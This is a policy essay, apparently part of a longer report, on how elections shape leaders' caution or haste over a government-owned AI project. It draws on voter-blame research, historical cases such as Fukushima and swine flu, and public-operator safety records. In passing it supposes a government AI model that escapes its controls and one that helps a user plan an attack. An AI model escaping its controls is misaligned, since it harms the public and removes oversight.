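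In Britain, Stuart Soroka (2006) found that people's pessimism about the economy responded much more to rising unemployment than to falling unemployment. Kappe (2013), in *Asymmetric Evaluations*, studied monthly polls from 1979 to 2011 that asked whether people were satisfied with how the government was running the country. He estimated that each percentage-point rise in unemployment reduced satisfaction by about 6.4 points. An equal fall raised it by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

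Lockwood and Rockey found much the same in elections for US state governor. The governor's party lost a noticeable share of the vote in counties where unemployment had risen over the two years before the election year, and gained little or nothing where it had fallen.

### Evidence that voters are even-handed

Other researchers found no sign of this bias in the 1980s, including Roderick Kiewiet in American election surveys and Michael Lewis-Beck in European ones. Nannestad and Paldam objected that a survey taken at one moment cannot show how voters react when the economy changes. But a study that followed British opinion from 1953 to 1987 also found no bias. In *The VP-function revisited* (2013), Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier concluded that the evidence was mixed.

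*Punishing without rewards* (Park 2019) is the broadest test. It used surveys from 122 elections in 42 democracies between 1996 and 2016 to compare support for the government with official economic figures and with people's own impressions of the economy. Some groups of voters punished more than they rewarded on some measures, but not consistently. Park concluded that it was still safe to assume that good and bad economies change support by equal amounts. If she is right, leaders who care about votes should accept considerably more risk than the caution view implies.

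Recent elections do not settle the question. In *A lesson from democracy's record year*, Letzing (2024) observes that many governments lost office in 2024 even where the economy was recovering or growing well. Voters could have been punishing failures without rewarding growth, or they may have thought the economy was bad because prices had risen sharply in many of these countries. In the United States, party loyalty seems to limit both punishment and reward. In *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era*, Schaffner and Soler (2025) found that partisans mostly stayed loyal in presidential elections from 2020 to 2024, except when they were suffering the most severe hardship.

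Two experiments support a negativity bias. *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* reports clear evidence that people respond unequally to good and bad information about an incumbent's record. *Leader effects in an era of negative politics* (2025) varied the competence, leadership, integrity and empathy of a fictitious candidate and found that bad traits influenced people most. Experiments make it easier to compare good and bad news of similar importance. But the participants had little else to judge the candidate by, whereas real voters have party loyalties and many other issues to consider.

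### Rewards and punishments for welfare reforms

Weaver developed his theory of blame avoidance largely to explain unpopular policies such as benefit cuts, so welfare reform is a particularly good test of it. In *Risky business*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) counted cuts and expansions to pensions and unemployment benefits in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. They tracked 13 aspects of the schemes, such as the pension age and how long an unemployed person could claim. They then compared these changes with average support for the government in the following year's polls, allowing for the economy and the government's time in office.

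| Programme | Change in support after one expansion (points) | Change in support after one cut (points) |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| British unemployment benefits | +2.3 | −0.6 |
| Danish pensions | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Danish unemployment benefits | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Only British pensions fit Weaver's expectation, and even there the difference between punishment and reward could be due to chance. For British unemployment benefits, the reward was clearly larger than the punishment. Governments in both countries could also cancel the effect of one pension cut by expanding pensions once in the same year.

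These results are less decisive than they look. The full analysis covers only about 50 years in each country, and British governments rarely expanded unemployment benefits. The Danish figures for unemployment benefits are little help in measuring rewards, because the government lost support when it expanded them. Lee and colleagues also suggest that politicians may hide cuts in technical rules and advertise expansions. If so, voters may still react more strongly to the losses they notice, but notice fewer of them because governments hide them.

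That explanation suggests that fear of blame would affect small and large AI failures differently. A minister could probably conceal a gradual decline in the quality of automated benefit decisions, or distract voters from it with a popular new service, but nobody could hide a week-long power cut.

Elections could make the project more cautious even if voters had no bias toward punishing failure, because a successful release and a disaster are rarely equal in size. If a new model saves most people a few minutes a week and an accident kills 200, even-handed voters would still react more to the accident. This argument depends on whether voters would blame the government for the accident, which we can't learn from economic figures.

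### Why preventing a disaster may win no votes

A pause in an AI project is a form of prevention, and the best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It distinguishes relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. It controls for lasting differences between counties and for national swings from one election to the next.

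Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

They offer several possible reasons. People receive relief payments personally but share flood defences with everyone else. Journalists report dramatic rescues more than routine preparation. The benefits of preparedness may arrive after the president has left office, and voters may care little about the distant future. Voters also cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations.

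This last problem would be worse for an AI pause. People can see a flood wall, and when a storm comes, engineers can estimate how much water it kept out. A pause leaves no comparable evidence, so a leader might gain no votes even if the pause prevented a catastrophe.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the common conclusion that voters do not want prevention. In national surveys in 2021 and 2023, most Americans wanted the government to spend more on it, even if this meant higher taxes or less money for relief. They also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent money on prevention over those who spent it on relief. Ballot measures to fund prevention were about as likely to pass as other ballot measures, which suggests that survey respondents were not just giving answers they thought respectable.

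Both findings could be true if voters rarely hear about prevention, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who argued that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information rather than experience with disasters. When they asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median person gave 48 per cent to preparedness, a far larger share than the government actually spends on it.

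A leader might therefore win some credit for a pause by explaining it well. The government could publish the results of a test in which the model had helped a user plan an attack, and show how engineers were fixing the problem. But announcing a pause would mean admitting that the government's own laboratory had made something dangerous, unlike building a flood wall to protect people from the weather. The government might also have to keep the most convincing evidence secret because it could help an attacker.

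Even a disaster elsewhere may not persuade voters of the value of prevention. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on the Journal of Politics Blog, reports a study of the severe German floods of July 2021, two months before a federal election. In surveys of more than 600,000 people, direct exposure to the floods had a negligible effect on concern about the climate and barely changed the likelihood of voting for the Green Party. So a leader who had paused an AI model could not count on winning votes even if a similar model caused an accident abroad.

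### Do voters blame leaders for bad luck?

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish leaders even for events no leader could have prevented. Political scientists call this *blind retrospection*. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Achen and Bartels found that President Woodrow Wilson did worse than expected that November in the parts of the state that depended on beach tourism.

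Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) tested this claim on fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that they affected presidential elections. Wilson's losses in New Jersey may have been a coincidence or a result of which places were compared. Achen and Bartels also found that voters punished governments for droughts and floods, so the wider argument does not depend only on shark attacks.

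Other researchers think voters ignore the bad luck and judge how the government responded. The Monkey Cage's *The Political Fallout of Natural Disasters* (2013) cites several studies in which incumbents gained support by acting in voters' interests after a disaster. *The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of this research, finds that voters reward relief and punish a slow response regardless of how well the government had prepared.

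Party loyalty also affects these judgments. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) argue in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* that a voter's reaction depends partly on the official's party. In an experiment by Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo, people relied less on party when they knew what each official's job was, which suggests that clear information can reduce this effect. After an AI accident, a published record of who approved the release might therefore make blame more accurate.

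*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) examined more than 10,000 candidate results from American mayoral elections between 1989 and 2021. A disaster shortly before the election, in the same quarter, raised the incumbent's vote share by more than 6 percentage points, while earlier disasters had no clear effect. Taheri Hosseinkhani attributes the gain to voters briefly rallying behind a visible leader. Disasters also reduced turnout by an average of 1.4 points, so part of the gain might reflect who managed to vote.

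Leaders would have no electoral reason to fear an AI disaster during a campaign if it had the same effect, but it might not. A mayor does not cause a hurricane, whereas a government that owned an AI laboratory would have built and approved the model that did the damage. Voters might support their leader after an AI-assisted attack by a foreign state, but turn against the same leader if the government's own model had escaped its controls.

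### Elections after man-made accidents

Transport accidents are a closer comparison because people can trace them to decisions about staff, equipment and safety rules. In February 2023, two trains collided head-on at Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people. A state-owned company ran the track, and automatic safety systems that might have prevented the crash were not fully working. The transport minister resigned, and the prime minister blamed the crash mainly on human error. The governing party's poll lead narrowed at first, but less than three months after the crash the party won about 41 per cent of the vote, slightly more than in 2019.

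The South Korean ferry Sewol sank in April 2014, killing about 300 people, most of them schoolchildren. A private company owned the ship, but many people blamed the government for poor regulation and a failed rescue. In local elections seven weeks later, the president's party still won 8 of the 17 contests for provincial governor and big-city mayor.

Both governing parties might have done better without the accidents, but the cases still give leaders some reason to doubt that a fatal accident during a campaign means certain defeat. Blame can also grow after an election. In Greece, hundreds of thousands of people joined protests on the second anniversary of the crash, and many accused the government of a cover-up.

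The form of government probably affects how much blame a leader faces. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier found very strong support for the idea that the economy influences votes more when responsibility is clear. The economy's effect is weaker when several parties share power or when the country depends heavily on foreign trade. By the same logic, an AI accident should do more electoral damage to a party that owns and runs the project alone than to one member of a large coalition.

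### What politicians believe about voters

Leaders act on what they expect voters to do, and those expectations may be wrong. Between March 2022 and March 2023, political scientists in the international POLPOP project interviewed 982 national and regional politicians from Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. The politicians and more than 12,000 citizens of the same countries answered the same eight questions about how people vote, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

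| Question about voters | Answer in the minimal view | How politicians differed from citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Do they blame governments fairly? | No, they blame them for things outside their control | More likely to give this answer, by over a point |
| Do they think about the short or the long term? | The short term | More likely, by over a point |
| Do they vote on one issue or many? | One | More likely, by over a point |
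| Do they choose leaders or parties' ideas? | Leaders | More likely, by nearly a point |
| Do they think of themselves or the country? | Themselves | More likely, by nearly a point |
| Do they judge the past or look to the future? | The past | A small difference, clear in only four countries |
| Do they vote by group identity or policy? | Identity | No clear difference |
| Are they well informed? | No | No clear difference |

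The researchers then grouped people who had given similar answers. Among politicians, 73 per cent held a minimal view of voters as short-sighted, poorly informed and quick to blame leaders unfairly. Only 16 per cent had a generally optimistic view, in which voters are fair, knowledgeable and interested in policy. Citizens were much more evenly divided, with about a third in each group. Most politicians in every country held the minimal view, but it was more common in Canada, Czechia and Israel than in Switzerland or Sweden.

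Politicians have more experience of elections than most citizens, so their pessimism may be justified. But they also have a personal reason to believe that voters blame them unfairly, since this makes their defeats easier to accept. Some of them seem to be mistaken, at least about disaster spending. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

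These beliefs appear to influence decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and Jack Lucas (2023) found that Canadian local politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were more likely to choose short-term solutions themselves. The belief may not have caused the choice, however, because politicians who prefer quick results may assume that voters do too.

### Why the same belief can lead to caution or haste

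A leader who thinks voters are short-sighted and unfair has good reason to delay a risky AI release until after an election. Voters would punish an accident during the campaign even if the engineers had taken every reasonable precaution.

But the same leader might hurry a release that promised quick and visible benefits. If voters remember only the last few months, a successful launch just before the election would win more support than one a year earlier. If they also give no credit for preventing harm, two more months of safety testing would delay the release without winning votes.

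Expecting unfair blame can also make a leader release a model sooner. Suppose criminals using other companies' models have a 10 per cent chance of shutting down the electricity supply before the election. Releasing the government's own model, which is good at finding and repairing software faults, would cut that chance to 4 per cent but add a 3 per cent chance that the new model itself causes a shutdown. A leader who expects blame only for shutdowns caused by the government's model will wait to avoid the 3 per cent risk, but one who expects blame for any shutdown will release the model because this reduces the total risk from 10 per cent to about 7.

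In this example, the leader who expects unfair blame makes the choice that is safer for the public. With different numbers, the same reasoning could lead to a reckless release. A leader convinced that voters would blame the government for every foreign cyberattack might overestimate how much the new model would help and approve it before anyone had tested it properly.

Pessimism about voters could also become self-fulfilling. A leader who assumed that voters would not reward a pause might call it a technical delay and say nothing about the danger. Voters would then see only a late project and have no reason to reward the leader, even if most of them wanted the government to be careful.

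## Technology decisions taken shortly before elections

Polls and experiments can't show how leaders decide when a real technology might fail shortly before an election. Germany's government had to make such a decision about its nuclear reactors in 2011, and American presidents made others about a swine flu vaccine in 1976, missile defence between 2000 and 2004, and the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

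### Germany's nuclear moratorium

In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan and reactors at Fukushima began to melt down. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was due to vote on 27 March. Merkel's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), had governed the state for five decades, and she needed a win there to be sure of a majority in the upper house of the federal parliament. On 14 March she suspended the extensions, and the next day she ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months while inspectors reviewed their safety.

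Ministers had learned little about the German reactors in those four days. In Arms Control Wonk's *Is Mrs. Merkel Irrational?* (2011), the nuclear specialist Mark Hibbs found no technical reason to shut them at once, since a tsunami like Japan's could not happen in Germany. He thought the coming election had influenced everything Merkel did about nuclear power that fortnight. OSW's *Germany’s reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), published the day after the shutdown order, similarly argued that the government still believed in nuclear power as a temporary source of energy, and mainly wanted to look decisive and calm the public before the vote.

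The most direct evidence, which is also the most disputed, comes from a meeting on 14 March at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, discussed the moratorium with industry leaders. According to leaked minutes reported by DW, he told them that the state elections had put politicians under pressure and that this meant their decisions were not always very rational. Brüderle told parliament that the report was wrong. The industry federation that hosted the meeting also said its minutes misrepresented him, according to Energy Daily, though DW noted that the federation's head was a political ally.

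The chance of a nuclear accident in any fortnight was tiny, so shutting the reactors could hardly have prevented one during the campaign. The CDU had more to fear from its own record. Stefan Mappus, its premier in Baden-Württemberg, had campaigned to keep two old reactors open, and the pictures from Japan made that look reckless. He announced that one of them would close permanently. The decision was what Weaver calls "jumping on the bandwagon", but it also reduced the risk of an accident.

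A survey cited by The Local (2011) found that nearly seven in ten voters thought the moratorium was "pure electioneering", and the head of the polling company Forsa said that it had clearly hurt the CDU. Nearly half of voters called energy the most important issue, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*, and went on to lead a German state government for the first time. The CDU's sudden caution evidently did not prevent its defeat, although the party had other troubles, including protests against a railway project in Stuttgart.

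That summer, after the campaign, the federal parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Merkel may have changed her mind about the danger, or she may have expected public opposition to nuclear power to last until the next federal election. Either way, the moratorium is good evidence that leaders become cautious about a hazard that voters can see. But coal replaced some of the lost electricity, and deaths from air pollution do not happen on a particular date that a journalist could connect with the decision.

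### Missile defence under Clinton and Bush

By the summer of 2000 President Bill Clinton had to decide whether to start building a system to shoot down missiles aimed at the United States. Two of the three attempts to hit a target had failed, most recently in July, when the interceptor did not separate from its rocket. On 1 September, nine weeks before the presidential election, Clinton left the decision to his successor. In *Remarks by President Bill Clinton On National Missile Defense*, he called the technology "not yet proven" and cited opposition from NATO allies. The White House's fact sheet, *National Missile Defense* (2000), described the system as promising enough to keep testing.

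Clinton had little to lose by waiting. He said the deferral would barely affect when the system could be ready, which the Arms Control Association took as an admission that the system was already behind schedule. Vice-President Al Gore, the Democratic candidate, supported the decision and pointed out that 16 of 19 flight tests remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Shelves Missile Defense*. His opponent, George W. Bush, called the decision further evidence that the administration was weak on defence. Bush also promised to deploy a system "at the earliest possible date", according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Clinton rejects early deployment of national missile defense*.

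There is little evidence that Clinton was thinking of the election. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* argued that he delayed because he lacked political will, not because of any unavoidable technical problem. But the Heritage Foundation wanted the system built, and the failed tests are enough to explain the decision. Few voters seem to have cared. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, cites unnamed polls in which only 1 per cent of Americans called missile defence the top election issue and nearly a third thought the country already had one. Approving construction in September also could not have caused an accident by November. Clinton's choice was cautious, but he left the decision to the next president, which blame-shifting explains at least as well as caution does.

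Bush, by contrast, ordered the Pentagon in December 2002, days after another failed test, to have the first interceptors in place by 2004, the year he would seek re-election. He had better test results than Clinton, since interceptors had hit their targets in four of the five most recent tests, though in artificial conditions. Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. The Pentagon attempted no interception between Bush's order and the election, partly because a new rocket was late. In its next attempt, that December, the interceptor failed to launch.

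Bush had reasons for haste that had nothing to do with votes, such as North Korea's weapons programme and his promise from the 2000 campaign. But the timing was convenient, and he praised the system while campaigning. A missile defence system is unusually safe for a leader to deploy early, because it can fail visibly only in a test or an attack. If neither happens before the vote, the leader can claim credit for a system that may not work. A state-owned AI project could offer the same temptation with a model for defending the power grid, which would appear to work until someone attacked the grid.

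### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Fear of blame can also lead a government to take a risk with a new medicine. Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu, and one died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. The virus was a swine flu of the type doctors then thought had caused the 1918–19 pandemic, as the public health specialist Harvey Fineberg recalled on WNYC Studios. Fineberg and the historian Richard Neustadt interviewed the main participants for the standard account of the government's response.

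*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how an uncertain warning grew stronger as officials passed it upwards. Scientists knew that the virus had spread among recruits at one base and could say only that an epidemic was possible. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating almost everyone in the country, arguing that the administration could tolerate wasted money better than unnecessary deaths. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the budget office that the virus was expected to kill a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, the day after he lost a primary election to Ronald Reagan and seven months before the general election.

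Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee that advised Sencer, suggested a safer plan, which was to make the vaccine and store it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially with 200 million people. But he had made the point so mildly that other members barely remembered it.

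Stockpiling would have spared the public an unnecessary vaccine but left Ford open to blame if the virus had spread faster than doctors could give the injections. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that a government could not tell voters after an epidemic that the chance had seemed too small to act on. That is perhaps the clearest statement by anyone in these episodes that he was thinking about voters. It does not prove that Ford was trying to win votes, and Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on overconfident experts and on officials who decided more that spring than they needed to.

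The drug companies' insurers were more cautious than the president. They refused to cover claims for side effects, and in August Congress made the federal government liable instead. Vaccination began in October, and Ford had his own injection on television. He lost the election on 2 November. Doctors connected the vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome only after the election, and the government stopped the programme in December. According to the summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's report, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and swine flu never reappeared.

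In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg treat it as obvious that Ford should not have made himself the public face of the programme. A president who has publicly promised a vaccine for everyone will find it harder to stop when the expected epidemic does not arrive. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described President Obama's advisers as facing the same choice in that year's swine flu outbreak, between neglecting public health and giving people a treatment they might not need.

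An AI project could face a similar choice if intelligence agencies warned that a hostile state was about to use AI to attack hospitals. The government could release a poorly tested defensive model to every hospital at once, or finish testing it and keep it ready for release. If the attack came before the model was released, the leader would be easier to blame for holding it back.

### The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020

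In 2020 President Donald Trump wanted a vaccine quickly, but the drug regulator, the FDA, resisted. He repeatedly insisted that the agency could authorise one before the election on 3 November, although senior government scientists doubted it, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. The FDA had drafted guidance that asked companies to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. The large American trials could not meet that standard before the vote because they had begun only in late July and gave two doses several weeks apart.

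The agency had medical reasons for the rule, since serious side effects of vaccines, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, usually begin within about six weeks. It also asked for at least five severe cases of Covid-19 among volunteers given a placebo, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Without such cases, a trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented serious illness.

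White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, held up the guidance, according to New York Times reporting summarised in KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. On 6 October the agency bypassed them by putting the criteria in the briefing papers for an advisory committee meeting. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reports that the White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards. But two officials told GBH that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review.

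Trump's reaction makes that hard to believe. He complained on Twitter that the rules made it harder to approve vaccines before Election Day and called them "just another political hit job", according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020). This is much better evidence of an electoral motive than we have for Clinton or Ford.

The White House also had a serious argument for speed. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* reports that officials said the two-month rule could delay vaccines unreasonably. Covid-19 was killing about 700 Americans a day at the time. The pressure continued after the election. In December Meadows reportedly told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign, though Hahn disputed the account.

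The regulators also had reason to fear blame. Earlier in the year they had cleared a malaria drug and blood plasma as emergency treatments on weaker evidence, and The Washington Post described the vaccine standards as an effort to restore confidence in the agency. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine centre, publicly explained the standards two days after their release. Some observers thought the standards would delay an authorisation until after the election (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*), so the regulators also risked being accused of playing politics.

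The guidance was not legally binding, but a company that ignored it would still have needed authorisation from the same agency. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and the FDA authorised it on 11 December. Since Pfizer's results came after the election, the guidance was probably not the only obstacle to an earlier authorisation.

Trump's actions fit the risk-taking view, while the regulators' fit the caution view. The regulators prevailed partly because they could publish their standards without the president's permission, which a safety office in a secret AI project might be unable to do.

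### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Time before the election | Failure that voters could have noticed before the vote | Evidence that the election mattered | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel shuts seven reactors, March 2011 | 12 days | Seeming to ignore the lesson of Fukushima | Good, but ministers denied it | Caution |
| Clinton defers missile defence, September 2000 | Nine weeks | Another failed test, or seeming weak on defence | Weak | Caution or blame-shifting |
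| Bush orders interceptors by 2004, December 2002 | 23 months, with the deadline in election year | A broken promise, or a failed test | Moderate, mostly from the date | Risk-taking |
| Ford orders mass vaccination, March 1976 | Seven months | An epidemic with no vaccine ready | Moderate | Risk-taking, from fear of blame for doing nothing |
| Trump's White House resists the two-month rule, autumn 2020 | Four weeks | No vaccine by polling day | Strong | Risk-taking by the president, caution by the regulators |

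Historians know these episodes well because each produced a public quarrel, a leak or an official inquiry. A minister who quietly delayed a launch until after an election would have left much less evidence. These cases therefore can't show how often elections make leaders careful, and politicians and experts probably clash less often than the cases suggest.

These cases suggest that leaders respond to whichever danger is in the news. Merkel shut reactors in March 2011, when voters were watching reactors explode. Ford in 1976 and Trump in 2020 wanted vaccines quickly, when voters were hearing about a deadly virus. If that pattern holds, a leader would be more likely to pause an AI project after a laboratory accident than after a rival's breakthrough.

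### Nuclear policy in other countries after Fukushima

Fukushima also allows a broader comparison, because it shocked governments everywhere at once, when some were close to an election and others were not. Chien (2013) compared six governments in *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?* Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy reversed or suspended their nuclear power plans, while the United States, France and India went ahead with theirs.

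The dates of their next national votes fit the idea that elections encourage caution. Italy held a referendum on nuclear power three months after the accident, Switzerland elected its parliament after seven months and Taiwan elected a president after ten. France's next presidential election came after 13 months, America's after 20, and India's next parliamentary election after three years.

Six countries chosen for their different responses are weak evidence. France got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear reactors and Italy had none in operation, so Italy could give up its plans far more easily. Chien concluded that no single factor explains how governments respond to a crisis. A later article, Chien (2014), in *Crisis and Essence of Choice*, examined elections, past experience and political institutions together in six European countries, including Germany. This approach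 is more sensible, but six countries are too few to separate the effects of three factors.

Italy's vote also shows how a leader can use a pause to avoid a decision. Silvio Berlusconi's government shelved its nuclear plans that spring, and he admitted he wanted to prevent the referendum and return to the subject once the public had calmed down. The referendum went ahead, and 94 per cent of voters rejected nuclear power.

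Protest may matter more than the date of the next election. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) covers 12 established democracies for two years after the accident. It suggests that governments are more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and has the support of major political allies. Germany had all three. The day after the accident began, 60,000 people formed a human chain from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart, and the Greens and Social Democrats were ready to govern together. An election may have helped mainly by giving the protesters a deadline.

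In *Explaining Nuclear Policy Reversals*, Müller, Thurner and Schulze found that the main parties in Western Europe were remarkably willing to change their positions on nuclear policy when a place in government was at stake. This supports the idea that competition for office affects decisions about dangerous technology. The effect is not always caution, since a party that needs votes or coalition partners could just as easily abandon a nuclear phase-out.

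The largest of these studies, *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption* (Kim, Yasmine and colleagues, 2023), covered 51 countries that had wanted nuclear power between 1960 and 2020 but had no working plant by the end of that period. Governments suspended, postponed or scrapped their plans mostly after a major nuclear accident or after a leader with a different base of support took over.

A new leader can cancel a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake, which may explain the pattern. South Korea's Moon Jae-in suspended work on two reactors after winning the presidency in 2017, then let it resume after a public consultation. A troubled AI project might continue until the government that started it lost office. However, Kim and colleagues did not measure how close the next election was, and their data include dictatorships.

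### Elections and war

Researchers have measured the effect of elections much better for war than for technology, because they can use two centuries of conflicts with known dates. War resembles a state-owned AI project in that the head of government approves something that may kill many people and has no private company to blame if it goes badly.

Gaubatz (1991) found in *Election Cycles and War* that, over 200 years, democracies tended to enter more wars early in the electoral cycle and fewer late in it. In his later book, *Elections and War*, he also reported significantly fewer wars before elections, despite differences in how the public felt about conflict, and called this a pattern of democratic states in general. Some of the pattern could arise because prime ministers in many countries can choose when to hold an election and may avoid times when war seems likely. But it is also what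 one would expect if leaders feared casualties during a campaign.

Term limits provide a different test, because a leader who cannot stand again has less to fear from voters. Democracies almost never fight each other, but Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) find in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* that when at least one of two democracies limits its leader's time in office, the pair is as likely to come into conflict as a pair that includes an autocracy. They also find that in democracies that allow two terms, conflict is more likely in a leader's second term than in the first.

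Conconi and colleagues explain this with a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and the hope of re-election gives leaders a reason to keep the peace. Leaders in a final term lack that reason. Comparing terms is especially useful because it keeps the countries and constitutions the same, though second-term leaders also have more experience and may be more confident.

*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and also found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start international disputes. But a recession made leaders more likely to start one only if they could still stand for re-election. So the prospect of an election seems to restrain leaders in ordinary times, but may encourage them to take risks when a bad economy threatens their jobs.

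The results on term limits match what Bernecker and colleagues found for American governors, who experimented more with welfare rules when they could not run again. If these findings apply to AI, a government-owned project would be riskiest under a leader in a final term, such as Donald Trump in 2026. Such leaders may still care about their party's next candidate, as Clinton presumably did about Gore.

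### Postponed decisions in wartime

Leaders may be postponing wars until after elections, so fewer wars beforehand does not necessarily mean fewer overall. According to *War on the Ballot Review*, a review of Payne's book, President Lyndon Johnson told his national security adviser in March 1964 that he had to win an election, "and then you can make a decision" about Vietnam. Johnson won that November and sent large numbers of American combat troops to Vietnam the following year.

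Richard Nixon had to decide when to leave Vietnam. In August 1972, while considering what to do there, he told Henry Kissinger that "winning the election is terribly important", ABC15 reports. Payne says that promises made in one campaign can also limit what a president does long afterwards. According to the University of Oxford's account of his research, electoral concerns led presidents to miss chances to reduce the human toll and the expense of each war he studied.

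Johnson's delay did not make the war any easier to win. Postponing the release of an AI model could do more good, but only if engineers use the time for testing.

Evidence on war is least useful for dangers that arise during training. A leader can avoid starting a war by doing nothing, but a dangerous training run continues unless someone stops it. Letting it continue is also not a public act, and any casualties would not appear in the news as soon as those of a war.

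The effect of elections also depends on the rival. In Conconi and colleagues' model, peace between democracies depends partly on both leaders wanting another term. The same motive could help restrain the elected governments in a joint AI project, but China's leaders do not face competitive elections. An American president who paused before a vote could therefore not count on elections to slow a Chinese laboratory as well.

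## Are government-owned operators safer than private ones?

The caution view implies that governments take more care with a dangerous technology when they own it, because voters can blame them directly for an accident. If so, publicly owned plants should have better safety records than private plants doing the same work. The United States is a good place to check this, because its public and private operators run power stations, hospitals and waterworks under the same federal rules.

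### Public and private operators under the same rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, expected public operators to break the rules more often than private ones. A private company that needs a new filter can usually pass the expense on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices. Breaking the rules is also less risky for a public operator. A regulator can fine a company heavily or close it, but a fine on a city waterworks falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't close the city's only waterworks.

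Public operators also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, fought environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. After the TVA lost in court, Congress exempted the dam from those laws.

To test their theory, Konisky and Teodoro used official records of air pollution at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. About one in eight of these facilities was publicly owned. They also examined 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and about nine in ten were public. They controlled for the size and type of each operator, its past violations, local incomes and differences between states.

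| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air pollution violations | About 20% more likely |
| Violations of health standards for drinking water | About 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results properly | About 29% more |
| A fine after breaking air pollution rules | About 20% less likely |
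| Formal action after a drinking water violation | About 3 points less likely, which could be chance |

Most of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a typical year, so a 20 per cent increase means one more violator per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large polluter, public operators still did worse, but the gap could be due to chance. In an earlier study of water utilities, published in 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's figures contain several differences and are broadly consistent with their own after allowing for the different methods.

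The failures to test and report matter most for AI. A waterworks may violate a health standard because its river is polluted, but a missed sample is nearly always the management's fault. Leaders of a state-owned AI project might also neglect testing if they feared bad news.

The waterworks' violations may have had little to do with fear, though. Konisky told UPI (2015) that they do not necessarily show that public bodies are more reckless, because public bodies often find it harder to raise money for compliance. A national AI project could probably raise money more easily than a small town's waterworks. But it would be at least as hard for a regulator to punish, since a fine would only move public money around and closing the project could look like surrender to a rival country.

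Supporters of the caution view can fairly object that few voters hear about a missed water sample. Their argument is about disasters that everyone notices, and these records contain hardly any. Still, the study shows that public ownership alone doesn't make managers careful about the routine work that prevents disasters.

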